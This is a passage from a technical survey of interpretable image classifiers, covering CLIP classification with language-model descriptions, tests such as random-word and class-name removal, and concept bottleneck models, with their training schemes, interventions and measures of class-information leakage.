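Feature-generating models go furthest in removing attributes from the decision, and *Feature Generating Networks for Zero-Shot Learning* (2017) is the main early example. A generator network learns from familiar classes to turn a class's signature and random noise into the features that an image encoder might compute for a photograph of that class. It can then produce any number of artificial training examples from the signature of an unseen class. The designers train an ordinary classifier on real features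 from the familiar classes and artificial features from the unseen classes. This helps in generalised zero-shot tests, where a model trained only on familiar classes tends to choose them too often.

The finished classifier predicts a class directly from features. It doesn't use the signatures or compute attribute scores that a reviewer could read or correct. A developer can still test a signature's influence by changing "spots" from 1 to 0 for leopards, generating new features, retraining the classifier and counting how many predictions change. Changed predictions would show that the description of leopards affected the classifier, but not whether the spots in a particular photograph affected that photograph's class.

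### Descriptions in place of signatures

CLIP can label attributes, and it can also classify images without any signatures. It converts images and texts into vectors, and it is trained to make the vectors of matching pairs similar. To classify a photograph, a user writes a text such as "a photo of a hen" for each candidate class and picks the class whose text vector is most similar to the image vector. This classifier uses only the class names and shows no attributes.

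Menon and Vondrick (2022), in *Visual Classification via Description from Large Language Models*, tried to restore the attributes. They asked GPT-3, a language model, for visual features that distinguish each class in a photograph, and it produced lists of short descriptions. For a class c with a list D(c), the score of an image x is the average

s(c, x) = (1 / |D(c)|) × Σ φ(d, x),

where the sum runs over the descriptions d in the list, |D(c)| is their number, and φ(d, x) is the similarity that CLIP computes between a description and the image. The class with the highest average wins. Because the score is an average, a reviewer can list its terms and see which were highest. Menon and Vondrick therefore call the model explainable by construction.

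Each text also contains the class name, as in "hen, which has a beak", because many descriptions are relative. A mouse's "long tail" is shorter than an elephant's "short tail". Including the name makes the similarity score for each description hard to interpret. Suppose CLIP gives a photograph of a hen a similarity of 0.30 to "hen, which has a beak" and 0.29 to "hen" alone. A chart of the scores would show a tall bar for the beak, but nearly all of its height would come from the word "hen", and it would be almost as tall if the hen's head were outside the picture.

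Menon and Vondrick found that GPT-3's descriptions improved accuracy on all eight datasets they tested. With a small CLIP model, accuracy rose from 58.5% to 63.0% on ImageNet, but only from 52.0% to 52.6% on the CUB birds. GPT-3 sometimes described the wrong thing. For example, it described the scooter class "Vespa" as a wasp, which is what the word means in Italian. CLIP also matched some descriptions to images wrongly, such as "jaguar, which is a large, stocky cat" to stock photos of jaguars.

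Two of their experiments suggest that the descriptions do have some effect. In one, they added photographs of the Wordle game and of the *Ever Given*, the ship that blocked the Suez Canal. Both became famous after CLIP was trained. With GPT-3's descriptions, the method ranked all the photographs among its top ten matches for the two classes, while with names alone it found almost none. In the other, they widened the description "a groom wearing a tuxedo" to include clothing such as dashikis and kimonos, and the model recognised weddings from more cultures. Both experiments used small, specially collected sets of images, but these are good cases to test because the class name alone gives CLIP too little help.

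### Random words instead of descriptions

Descriptions may improve accuracy for reasons other than their meaning. Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Waffling around for Performance*, tested this by replacing the descriptions with random words such as "foot loud" and random strings of characters. Their method, WaffleCLIP, keeps the class name in each text and averages the similarities in the same way. They also shuffled GPT-3's descriptions in several ways. The table gives a small CLIP model's accuracy on CUB and its average accuracy over eight datasets, including CUB.

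| Text added to the class name | Eight datasets | CUB |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-3's descriptions of the class | 58.6% | 52.5% |
| Random words and characters | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| The same random selection of GPT-3 descriptions for every class | 58.2% | 52.6% |
| The class's descriptions with their words shuffled | 57.6% | 52.2% |
| Another class's descriptions | 55.0% | 52.5% |

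Random text gave the same average improvement as the real descriptions. With a larger CLIP model, average accuracy was 69.0% for random text and 69.1% for descriptions, and with a third model it was 54.2% and 54.8%. Roth and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement comes from averaging many versions of a text, which gives a more stable estimate of how CLIP represents the meaning of the class name.

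The measured benefit of descriptions also depends on the wording of the baseline. Menon and Vondrick found that their descriptions improved on plain class names by 4.5 percentage points on ImageNet. Roth and colleagues began every text with "A photo of a", whether or not it included a description. This raised the baseline to 62.0%, and the descriptions then added only 1.1 points.

On birds, giving each species another species' descriptions had no measurable effect on accuracy. This is the most troubling result for anyone who wants to use the attributes to interpret predictions, because the classifier could display the wrong species' features next to a correct answer.

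On other datasets, the wrong descriptions lowered accuracy. On satellite images it fell from 43.3% to 33.6%, and on the eight datasets together it was lower than with no descriptions. The text therefore influences the decision, at least when it is misleading. Roth and colleagues note that descriptions often contain words specific to their class, so swapping them can push CLIP towards a different class. This would explain why wrong descriptions can reduce accuracy even though correct ones help no more than random words.

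They also found that real descriptions changed more of the predictions made with class names alone than random text did, even where overall accuracy was similar. When the texts also named a broad category such as "bird" or "food", random text reached an average accuracy of 59.5%, and adding GPT-3's descriptions raised it to 60.2%. So the descriptions have a small effect of their own, but it need not come from matching single features. When the team scored each class by its best-matching description instead of the average across its descriptions, accuracy over 11 datasets fell from 56.1% to 54.7%, slightly below plain CLIP.

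### What remains when the class name is gone

Later methods often kept the same format. *Helping CLIP See Both the Forest and the Trees* (2025) still describes the standard text as a photo of a named class "which (is/has/etc)" a given feature. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) examined how including class names affects attempts to measure the quality of descriptions. With the names included, it found no consistent relation between classification accuracy and a measure of how well the descriptions aligned with the images. It found clearer trends after removing the names. The paper suggests that even carefully written descriptions may rely too much on the class name.

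*Data Descriptions from Large Language Models with Influence Estimation* (2025) gives a more favourable account. It selects the descriptions that help a model most, and these outperformed several other sets, including Menon and Vondrick's. It concludes that the improvement comes from choosing informative text, not merely from adding text. The comparison shows that some texts work better than others, but a text can do so by making the class name clearer to CLIP. Higher accuracy therefore doesn't prove that the model checked the image for the described feature.

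In the most direct test, Gare, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names*, gave CLIP Menon and Vondrick's descriptions without the class names, so that "hen, which has a beak" became "a beak". They then used labelled training images to find which attributes from a large list best fitted each class, instead of asking a language model what the class looks like.

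| Text given to CLIP | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| Class name only | 55.3% |
| Class name and language-model descriptions | 59.5% |
| Class name and 100 attributes chosen from images | 60.8% |
| Language-model descriptions without the class name | 15.5% |
| Five attributes chosen from the same descriptions, without the class name | 19.4% |
| Five attributes chosen from a larger list, without the class name | 23.8% |
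| The whole larger list, weighted for each class, without the class name | 45.5% |

Removing the class name lowered accuracy on ImageNet from 59.5% to 15.5%. Guessing among the 1,000 classes would give 0.1%, so the descriptions contain some usable information, but they could not have produced most of the correct answers alone. Gare and colleagues conclude that the improvements from such descriptions are not evidence that the model recognised attributes.

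The test somewhat understates the value of the descriptions, because a phrase like "long tail" has no reference point without the name. It also measures how well the descriptions work alone, whereas the random-word test measures what they add to the name. Despite their different weaknesses, both tests suggest that most of the accuracy comes from the name. Gare and colleagues ran their accuracy tests on only one small CLIP model, so the exact figures may not apply to newer models.

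Choosing attributes from images helps, but it requires labelled pictures of the classes, so the method is no longer strictly zero-shot. Its best result without class names uses 16 images per class and gives every class a weight for every attribute on a list far too long for a person to read. The method also doesn't guarantee that a chosen word's score measures the attribute the word names, because it can keep any word whose score happens to separate the classes. In a related test, Gare and colleagues trained a linear classifier on image scores for 1,024 texts. It reached 71.1% when the texts were attributes and still reached 65.4% when they were random strings.

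They also describe their few-shot classification model as a readable list of words. With one image per class, it reached 60.1% on ImageNet, but the figure was only 23.2% with bare attributes, even using the full list. The readable words therefore account for much less of the 60.1% than a reader might think.

A text description can count against the right answer when an image is unusual. Language models describe strawberries as red, for example, but the strawberries in one ImageNet variant are colourless line drawings. Gare and colleagues also collected pictures of fruit and vegetables in unusual colours, such as yellow aubergines and purple lemons. Plain CLIP's accuracy was 81.0% on ordinary pictures and 51.3% on these. Adding attributes chosen from images raised accuracy on the unusual pictures only to 55.1%. Editing the attributes by hand, for example by replacing "yellow" with "purple"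 for a lemon, helped slightly but did not close the gap. This result is less encouraging than that of the wedding experiment, even though a person can see exactly which attribute is wrong.

Gare and colleagues recommend that anyone who claims to explain decisions through descriptions should report accuracy without class names. A reviewer can easily add the random-word and swapped-description tests, since they change only the text and require no retraining. The same concern applies to concept bottleneck models that take their attributes from a language model, although in these models a trained label predictor also determines how much each attribute counts.

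## Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model learns from labelled images how much each attribute should count towards each class, instead of relying on a signature or a text description. In the simplest version, a reviewer can use a pocket calculator to check how the attribute scores led to the class.

### From image to class

A concept bottleneck model extracts features from an image, uses them to predict attribute scores, and predicts the class from those scores. Koh and colleagues built theirs from ordinary image classifiers by resizing one layer to have one output per attribute and training each output to match the labels for its attribute. The model needs those labels only during training, because it predicts the scores for new images itself.

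The design assumes that once the attributes c are known, the image x gives no further information about the class y, which Knab and colleagues write as y ⊥ x | c. The model's own output automatically satisfies a version of this assumption because the label predictor receives only the scores, but real classes often violate it. If two species differ only in leg colour and the list has no attribute for legs, the model must either confuse the species or encode the difference in another attribute's score, which is called leakage.

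Ordinary training doesn't prevent an attribute's internal value from containing information about more than that attribute. The diagrams in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) show that a concept bottleneck model learns to predict each attribute from its internal value, but the attribute isn't required to predict the value. A value that reveals whether a beak is cone-shaped can therefore also contain other information.

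### One decision by hand

The most readable label predictor is linear. If sⱼ is the score for attribute j, the total for class c is

T_c = b_c + Σⱼ w_cj × sⱼ,

where w_cj is the weight of the attribute for that class and b_c is a starting value. Each product w_cj × sⱼ is the attribute's *contribution*. The class with the highest total wins.

Here is an invented model for the two blue birds, with a black face mask as a fourth attribute:

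| Attribute | Score | Weight for grosbeak | Contribution | Weight for bunting | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue belly | 0.9 | 2 | 1.8 | 2 | 1.8 |
| Cone-shaped beak | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Rusty wing bars | 0.8 | 3 | 2.4 | −2 | −1.6 |
| Black face mask | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | −1 | −0.4 |
| Starting value | | | −2.0 | | 0.0 |
| Total | | | 3.5 | | 0.7 |

The model picks the grosbeak. It turns the totals into probabilities by raising e to the power of each total and dividing each result by the sum of the results for all classes, which gives the grosbeak a probability of 94%.

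A display that listed only the grosbeak's contributions would rank "blue belly" second, at 1.8, even though it cancels out in the comparison with the bunting, as fur did for the leopard and the panda. Subtracting one column from the other shows that the wing bars add 4.0 points to the difference and the mask adds 0.8, while the starting values reduce it by 2.0.

Suppose the birdwatcher intervenes again and sets the wing-bar score to 0. The grosbeak's score falls by 2.4 points to 1.1, and the bunting's rises by 1.6 to 2.3 because a penalty is removed. The model now picks the bunting, with a probability of 77%. Correcting the mask score to 0 instead would have reduced the grosbeak's lead from 2.8 to 2.0, and the model would still have picked the grosbeak.

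The weights also show how large an error in a score would change the answer. Each drop of 0.1 in the wing-bar score reduces the grosbeak's lead by 0.5, so the model chooses the other bird once the score falls below 0.24. Koh and colleagues call a statement such as "if the model had not detected the wing bars, it would have chosen the other bird" a counterfactual explanation. The explanation describes the model correctly even if the score does not depend on the wings in the image.

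Koh and colleagues used a linear label predictor for birds. For knee X-rays, they used a small three-layer neural network, which has no fixed weight for each attribute. A reviewer can still change an attribute's score in the X-ray model and see the result, but can't write out the decision as a sum of one contribution per attribute.

### Three ways to train the model

Koh and colleagues compared three training schemes. In the table, g is the part of the model that turns an image x into attribute scores, f is the part that predicts the class, c is the row of attribute labels and y is the correct class. L_C measures the error in the scores, summed over the attributes, and L_Y measures the error in the predicted class.

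| Scheme | What training minimises, summed over the training images | Input to the label predictor during training |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | L_C(g(x), c) for g; separately, L_Y(f(c), y) for f | The attribute labels |
| Sequential | L_C(g(x), c) for g; afterwards, L_Y(f(g(x)), y) for f | The finished scores |
| Joint | L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ × L_C(g(x), c) for both together | Scores that are still changing |

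In independent training, the label predictor is trained on attribute values of 0 and 1, not on the model's scores, so it learns only how attributes relate to classes. It can't learn that a score of 0.99 for "cone-shaped beak" usually means a grosbeak and 0.93 a bunting, or that the wing-bar detector is unreliable and deserves less weight. On a new picture, it receives scores such as 0.7, which never appeared in its training data.

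Sequential training first trains the concept detectors, then trains the label predictor on their fixed scores, so the scores do not change to suit the classes. The label predictor can learn to give a poor detector less weight, which is useful, but it can also use small differences in a score, such as 0.99 versus 0.93, to tell classes apart.

In joint training, species errors also influence the attribute scores. If a slightly higher beak score for grosbeaks would reduce species errors, training raises that score, as long as the gain outweighs the penalty for a less accurate attribute. The weight λ sets the size of that penalty. As λ approaches 0, the attribute labels lose all influence and the model becomes an ordinary network. With a very large λ, the model behaves like one trained sequentially.

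A designer can round the concept scores to limit the information that reaches the label predictor. Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, distinguish hard scores, which a threshold turns into yes or no, from soft scores, which remain probabilities. With hard scores, 0.99, 0.93 and 0.51 all become "yes". Rounding therefore also removes information about when the model was unsure.

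### What the first models achieved

The 2020 results made the design popular. The table gives the errors of Koh and colleagues' models on CUB and on the knee X-rays, where the models predict an arthritis grade from 0 to 3 and the error is root-mean-square error.

| Model | Birds: wrong species | Birds: wrong attributes | Knees: error in grade | Knees: error in attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 3.4% | 0.435 | 0.529 |
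| Sequential | 24.3% | 3.4% | 0.418 | 0.527 |
| Joint | 19.9% | 3.1% | 0.418 | 0.543 |
| Ordinary network | 17.5% | 9.3% | 0.441 | 0.680 |
| Ordinary network with attributes as an extra task | 16.2% | | 0.425 | |

On knee X-rays, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy, and the sequential model matched the ordinary network with only about a quarter of the training data. This may be because radiologists use the same attributes to assign the grade. On birds, the most accurate bottleneck was the joint model, whose attribute scores could change to improve species prediction.

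Attribute labels can help a network that has no bottleneck. The one in the last row learned to predict the attributes alongside the class and made the fewest mistakes on birds. The bottleneck models therefore seem to lose accuracy because they must predict the class from 112 scores alone, not because they learn the attributes. But the attribute outputs of the network without a bottleneck don't explain its decision, because changing them has no effect on the class.

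Koh and colleagues tested interventions by replacing predicted attribute scores with the dataset's attribute labels, which stood in for a human expert's corrections. Correcting two of the ten knee attributes reduced the error in the grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten corrected, the independent model did best, although it had been the weakest of the three without corrections. This is consistent with its training, which gave the label predictor only the dataset's attribute values as input.

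High accuracy before an intervention did not guarantee that correcting a model's attributes would help much. When Koh and colleagues trained a joint knee model with λ at 0.01, correcting its attributes made its grade predictions slightly worse. The same λ worked for the birds, perhaps partly because the penalty covers 112 bird attributes but only ten knee attributes, giving combined weights of 1.12 and 0.1. The team also replaced the three-layer label predictor for knees with a linear one, which is easier to read. Accuracy before intervention was similar, but corrections helped less, and the team could not explain why.

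For birds, an intervention needs extra steps. The label predictors of the sequential and joint models take logits, which are raw scores before the model converts them to values between 0 and 1. A logit has no natural value for "present" or "absent", so Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of each attribute's logits over the training images for "present" and the 5th for "absent". They also corrected related attributes together, because someone who says a wing is red also implies that it isn't black.

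Corrections improved the bird models substantially, but only after the team had corrected several groups of attributes, chosen in random order. A joint model that used probabilities instead of logits responded better to corrections, but it started with a higher error, 22.4% against 19.9%. Koh and colleagues call the bird results optimistic, partly because the corrections assume an expert who makes no mistakes. The corrections also came from attribute labels set by vote for each species, so a few groups of them can narrow down the species considerably. The team replaced a value only if the attribute was visible in the photograph, which removes the most unrealistic corrections.

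### Bottlenecks without attribute labels

Methods that don't use attribute labels for the training images need another source of meaning for their scores. Koh and colleagues' results suggest that a network never trained on the attributes may not contain them in an easily readable form. The attribute errors for the ordinary network in the table come from linear probes trained to predict the attributes from its features. On birds, the probes made about three times as many mistakes as the bottleneck models.

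Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, nevertheless start from a finished network and leave it unchanged. For "stripes", they collect 50 pairs of images with and without stripes and fit a straight boundary between the two groups in the network's feature space. The vector v at right angles to the boundary is the direction of "stripes". A new image with features z gets the score

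s = (z · v) / ‖v‖²,

which measures how far its features extend in that direction. If z = (3, 1) and v = (2, 0), the score is 6 / 4 = 1.5. A linear label predictor then learns the classes from these scores.

The people who sorted the example images decide what the score should mean. These images can come from another collection, which saves a lot of labelling, but nobody then checks whether the direction still represents stripes on the images that the model will classify. Yuksekgonul and colleagues report 58.8% accuracy on CUB, compared with 61.2% for the original network. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 everyday classes, accuracy fell from 70.1% to 52.0%, probably because the 170 attributes could not separate such similar classes. Their version with an added side channel recovers most of the lost accuracy.

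Their second method needs no example images. It uses CLIP's text vector for the word "stripes" as the direction, and takes the list of attributes from ConceptNet, a public database of facts such as "a cat has whiskers". This raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 to 60.0%. Which images count as striped now depends on CLIP, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues warn that CLIP is less reliable for specialised attributes, such as the "blue-whitish veil" that dermatologists look for in skin lesions.

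The method also works only if the image network is CLIP's own. In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Das and colleagues (2023) removed that limit and generated the list of concepts automatically. They asked GPT-3 for the most important features of each class, for things commonly seen around it, and for broader categories that include it. Answers to the second question can describe the background, so a concept with a high contribution may refer to an object's usual surroundings. For CUB, they asked only the first question. They then deleted phrases that were longer than 30 characters, too similar to a class name or to each other, or not a good match for any training image.

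To give the remaining phrases a score, they run CLIP on every training image and record how well each phrase matches. They then train one output per phrase on top of the chosen network until its pattern of high and low values resembles CLIP's. If q holds the output's values over all images and p holds CLIP's, both shifted and scaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the similarity is

sim = (q³ · p³) / (‖q³‖ × ‖p³‖),

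where the cubes apply to each value separately and make the most strongly matching images count most. An output keeps its name if the similarity on fresh images is at least 0.45, a threshold that Oikarinen and colleagues chose by hand. So GPT-3 proposes the name, CLIP supplies its meaning, and the threshold only checks that the output imitates CLIP. If CLIP scores "rusty wing bars" by recognising grosbeaks, a faithful imitation will do the same.

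The approach made large models practical. Its ImageNet model uses 4,505 attributes and reaches 72.0% accuracy, compared with 76.1% for the original network. On CUB, the approach reaches 74.3% without using the human attribute labels.

*VLG-CBM* (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024) describes a related method, LaBo, which also starts with attributes from a language model. It selects a smaller set using an optimisation in which a phrase adds less value if the set already contains a similar one. It then uses CLIP's scores directly instead of training a separate output to reproduce them. Here too, CLIP alone determines how high an image scores for a phrase.

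Srivastava and colleagues' method, VLG-CBM, gives the language model's phrases to the detector Grounding DINO so that labels rest on evidence from a specific part of the image. An image gets the label "yes" for a phrase if the detector is confident enough about at least one matching box. The method drops phrases that never receive a box, which should remove most attributes that aren't visible. The model then learns its scores from these labels and from cropped boxes, which it must label with the attribute they contain.

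The detector decides which phrases apply to each training image, but Srivastava and colleagues give it only the phrases that the language model wrote for that image's class. If "cone-shaped beak" is on the bunting's list but not on the grosbeak's, a grosbeak can never get that label, however clearly its beak is visible. The labels therefore depend partly on the class, so a model can again predict them from the species.

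Other methods find the features first and name them afterwards. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) lists standard techniques for finding features, such as principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the features vary most. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) describes Discover-then-Name, which trains a sparse autoencoder. This network learns a large set of directions and rebuilds each image's CLIP features from a few of them. The method then names each direction after the text whose CLIP vector is closest to it.

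The advantage is that the directions reflect patterns in the network's features rather than a preset list of words. A direction's name is weaker evidence of what it represents, because some text in the vocabulary is always the closest, even if none describes the direction well. A dermatologist also can't get a "blue-whitish veil" score from such a model unless the method happens to discover that concept.

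### Testing whether a name fits

*On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* compared several of these approaches on computer-generated pictures of single objects, such as a red striped square, whose true shape, colour and texture are known. The study first trained a label predictor for each model, as usual, then replaced it with a fixed rule that gives the right class whenever the attributes are right. With 36 classes, guessing would give about 3% accuracy.

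| Source of the attribute scores | Attributes right | Class right, trained predictor | Class right, fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples from the same kind of picture | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Examples from a very different kind of picture | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| True labels, 25% of them randomly wrong | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Label-free method with CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Label-free method with DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
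| VLG-CBM with Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

All the trained label predictors were almost perfect, even when the scores they used were poor measures of the named attributes, because they had learned how those scores related to the classes. The fixed rule could not compensate in this way because it treated each score as a measure of the attribute it was named after, as a human reader would.

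As the third row shows, bad labels do harm mainly when the mistakes are systematic. Random mistakes are unrelated to the image features, so they give the model no consistent pattern to learn and mostly cancel out. But if a labelling model reports a boat whenever it detects water, the new model can learn to label water as "boat".

As with Shapes3d, the machine labels were probably worse because the pictures are artificial, but the results still show that a model can classify perfectly even when its attribute names are nearly useless. For scores learned from example images, the study also provides a warning sign that doesn't require attribute labels for the new task. A classifier is trained to distinguish the example images from the task images by their features. The more easily it could separate them, the more errors the attribute scores contained, with a correlation above 0.9 in these synthetic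 pictures.

A concept bottleneck model can classify well even when its attribute names are meaningless. Suppose a network has two features, z₁ and z₂, and the best class score is z₁. A designer adds two attributes with invented names and random weights, "blick" = z₁ + z₂ and "dorp" = z₁ − z₂. The label predictor can recover z₁ by computing ½ × blick + ½ × dorp. Tapli and colleagues point out that this can happen whenever both stages are linear, because two linear steps combine into one. In their experiments, such models exceeded 85% accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes with random strings as attributes, and also with terms from Roman law.

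Srivastava and colleagues proved how quickly random attributes recover the original classifier. With d features and k random attributes, the average squared error in reproducing a linear class score with weights w is at most

λ_max × (1 − k/d) × ‖w‖² for k < d, and 0 for k ≥ d,

where λ_max is the largest variance of the features in any direction. Tapli and colleagues' remedy is to put a non-linear step into the part that computes the scores. Their accuracy on the 100 classes then fell by roughly 25 points with irrelevant words. This makes accuracy more sensitive to the choice of words, but it does not show that each relevant word has the right score, and Tapli and colleagues say that their final models still need tests for leakage.

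### How much a person can read

A model with few attributes is easier to inspect. Yuksekgonul and colleagues' skin-lesion model has only eight, all established medical signs, and it separates malignant from benign lesions almost as well as the original network. Its chance of ranking a random malignant lesion above a random benign one is about 0.95, compared with 0.96 for the original. Everyday categories usually need more attributes. The label-free ImageNet model has 4,505, and it would have about 4.5 million weights if each attribute counted towards each of the 1,000 classes.

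Designers therefore make the weights sparse, which means that most of them are exactly 0. During training they add the penalty

λ × [(1 − α) × ½ × Σw² + α × Σ|w|],

where the sums run over all weights and λ, unrelated to the one in joint training, sets the strength. The second term pushes small weights all the way to 0. Oikarinen and colleagues set α to 0.99 and chose the strength so that each class kept 25 to 35 weights. Srivastava and colleagues argue for five, the number that they think a user can check without much effort. They call the average number of non-zero weights per class the *number of effective concepts*.

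Showing only the five largest contributions of a model with more weights often leaves out attributes that its decision depends on. Srivastava and colleagues tested this on CUB by deleting all but the five largest weights for each class. This changed 49% of the label-free model's predictions and 81% of LaBo's. Only 0.12% of their own model's predictions changed, but they had trained it to use an average of five weights.

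Sparsity also makes it harder for a model to use meaningless attributes. In the example with "blick" and "dorp", a label predictor that may keep only one of the two weights can no longer recover z₁. Srivastava and colleagues compared methods at an average of five weights per class, and included a model with random attributes:

| Collection and image network | Random attributes | Label-free | LaBo | VLG-CBM |
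|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, CLIP | 25.4% | 31.4% | 42.0% | 60.4% |
| ImageNet, CLIP | 18.0% | 52.9% | 24.3% | 59.7% |
| CUB, network already trained on its species | 68.9% | 53.5% | | 75.8% |
| ImageNet, network already trained on its classes | 41.5% | 60.3% | | 73.2% |

Random attributes do poorly with CLIP's features, and Srivastava and colleagues conclude that the limit controls leakage. The third row weakens that conclusion. When the image network had already learned the 200 bird species, five random attributes per species were enough for 68.9%, more than the label-free model achieved with real words. Such a network has probably separated the species so well that almost any small set of feature combinations can identify them. A short explanation is then easy to read, but its length is little evidence that the names are right.

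Even with five weights per class, a user may have to read ten to understand why the model chose a grosbeak over a bunting, because the weights for both birds matter and may involve ten different attributes. An attribute's absence can also add to a class's score. VLG-CBM standardises its attribute scores, so an attribute that is weaker than average has a negative score. If the wing bars score −1.5 and their weight for the bunting is −2, they add 3 points to the bunting. Srivastava and colleagues found that the label-free model's explanations often relied on attributes that the picture lacked. Such explanations tell a reader less about what the model detected.

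## Class information hidden in attribute scores

An attribute score can encode the class. In the earlier example, a beak score of 0.99 meant a grosbeak and 0.93 meant a bunting. A simpler case shows how much a model can gain from this encoding.

Suppose a model has only the attribute "blue belly", which blue grosbeaks and indigo buntings share. The network distinguishes the species by the beak and outputs 0.9 for grosbeaks and 0.7 for buntings. A linear label predictor can then give the grosbeak class a total of 10 × s − 8, where s is the attribute score, and the bunting class a total of 0. The grosbeak total is 1 when s is 0.9 and −1 when s is 0.7, so the model classifies every bird correctly. Its attribute accuracy is also 100%, because both scores are above 0.5.

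Joint training can favor this code. With the usual loss, a model that can't separate two species has a class loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.69 per picture. A lead of 1 point for the right species reduces that to 0.31. Lowering the buntings' score from 0.9 to 0.7 adds 0.25 to the attribute loss, but only for buntings, so the average increase is about 0.13. With the weight λ on the attribute loss set to 1, the class loss falls by 0.38 and the attribute loss rises by 0.13, so the code lowers the total loss. In this example λ would have to be about 3 to cancel that benefit, and higher if the label predictor used larger weights.

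### The first demonstrations

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* tested for hidden class information by shrinking the bottleneck to a single attribute. It trained a separate model for each of the ten attributes, using the same knee X-rays as Koh and colleagues, and compared each model with an "oracle", a label predictor that receives the attribute's true value. One attribute reveals only part of the arthritis grade, so a model that passes on only that attribute should do about as well as the oracle. The table gives the root-mean-square error in the predicted grade.

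| Input to the label predictor | One attribute (lowest to highest of ten) | All ten attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Scores from joint training | 0.44 to 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Scores from sequential training | 0.56 to 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Scores from independent training | 0.58 to 0.79 | 0.44 |
| True values (oracle) | 0.59 to 0.80 | 0.16 |

The jointly trained model was nearly as accurate with any single attribute as with all ten. For the tenth attribute, the oracle's error was 0.80 and the joint model's was 0.44, so the joint model must have predicted the grade mostly from information other than the attribute itself. The test may exaggerate the problem in a full model. If the attribute loss is a sum over attributes, as in Koh and colleagues' version, the total penalty for distorting the scores is much smaller with one attribute than with ten.

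The study concludes that the other two training schemes performed about as well as the oracle, and that independent training may be the only one that works as intended. However, sequential models had a lower error than the oracle for nine of the ten attributes, by up to 0.09, and independent models did for six. A plausible reason is that a badly damaged knee tends to raise every score a little, so even a label predictor trained on true values benefits from the finer gradation in the scores.

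On the CUB birds, the study also estimated how much each attribute influenced the predicted species and compared these influences with the oracle's. The R² between the two would have been close to 1 if the models had used the attributes as the oracle did. It was 0.47 for sequential training and 0.24 for joint training.

Saralajew and colleagues credit two other early papers with showing that graded scores can carry class information that hard, yes-or-no scores can't: *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) and *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022). As a remedy, Havasi and colleagues proposed rounding the scores before the label predictor receives them.

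### What rounding removes

Rounding removes the code in the blue-belly example, because 0.9 and 0.7 both become 1, but it can't remove information in the pattern of yes-or-no answers. Eight such answers have 256 possible patterns, more than enough to give each of 200 bird species its own, and the usual version of CUB has 112 attributes.

Saralajew and colleagues measured how much class information the attribute scores retain. They trained concept bottleneck models jointly on CUB, froze them, and fitted linear probes to predict the species from the attribute scores alone.

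| Labels used to train the attributes | Species named from graded scores | Species named from rounded scores |
|---|---|---|
| One row of labels per species | 69.0% | 68.5% |
| Separate labels for each photograph | 57.2% | 52.1% |

With species labels, rounding barely reduced the probe's accuracy. Each species has its own row of yes-or-no answers, so a network that reproduces the row still identifies the species after rounding. With separate labels for each photograph, rounding lowered accuracy by about five points, to 52.1%, compared with only 37.5% from the workers' answers. The network may judge the attributes better than the workers did, but the difference could also come from systematic mistakes. If a network wrongly reports a striped wing for one species but not for a similar one, the mistake helps to tell them apart, and rounding preserves it.

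Hard scores still restrict a model when the attributes carry little information about the class and each picture has its own labels. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* includes two such cases, with computer-generated or tightly controlled pictures, in which the model must name an object's shape from attributes that mostly describe other properties. An ordinary concept bottleneck model named the shape correctly in 99.9% and 100% of pictures. An extension of the hard design, which predicts attributes in sequence so that each can depend on earlier ones, did so in 24.2% and 29.7%. On CUB, however, the extension reached 75.5%, compared with 77.6% for the ordinary model.

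### Measuring leakage in bits

Accuracy can't detect class information hidden in scores that all round to the correct answer. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares the information in the scores with the information in the true attribute values, using two quantities from information theory. The entropy H(y) measures how uncertain y is, in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The mutual information I(a, b) measures how much knowing a reduces the uncertainty about b.

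Write cᵢ for the true value of attribute i, ĉᵢ for the model's score and y for the class. The *concepts-task leakage* of attribute i is the extra information that its score carries about the class:

CTLᵢ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ, y) / H(y) − I(cᵢ, y) / H(y)).

The *interconcept leakage* of attributes i and j is the extra information that their scores carry about each other:

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ, ĉⱼ) / √(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ, cⱼ) / √(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ))).

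Each score lies between 0 and 1. A model's overall CTL is the average over its attributes, and its overall ICL is the average over pairs of different attributes. Both formulas subtract the information in the true values because an attribute is supposed to carry information about the class, and some attributes' true values are correlated.

One of the artificial tasks that Parisini and colleagues use has two attributes, and y is "yes" if at least one is present. Suppose each attribute is independently present half the time. y is "yes" in three cases out of four, so H(y) is 0.81 bits. If the first attribute is present, y is certain, and if it is absent, "yes" and "no" are equally likely, so knowing the true first attribute leaves an average of 0.5 bits of uncertainty. It therefore removes 0.81 − 0.5 = 0.31 bits, or 38% of the uncertainty about y.

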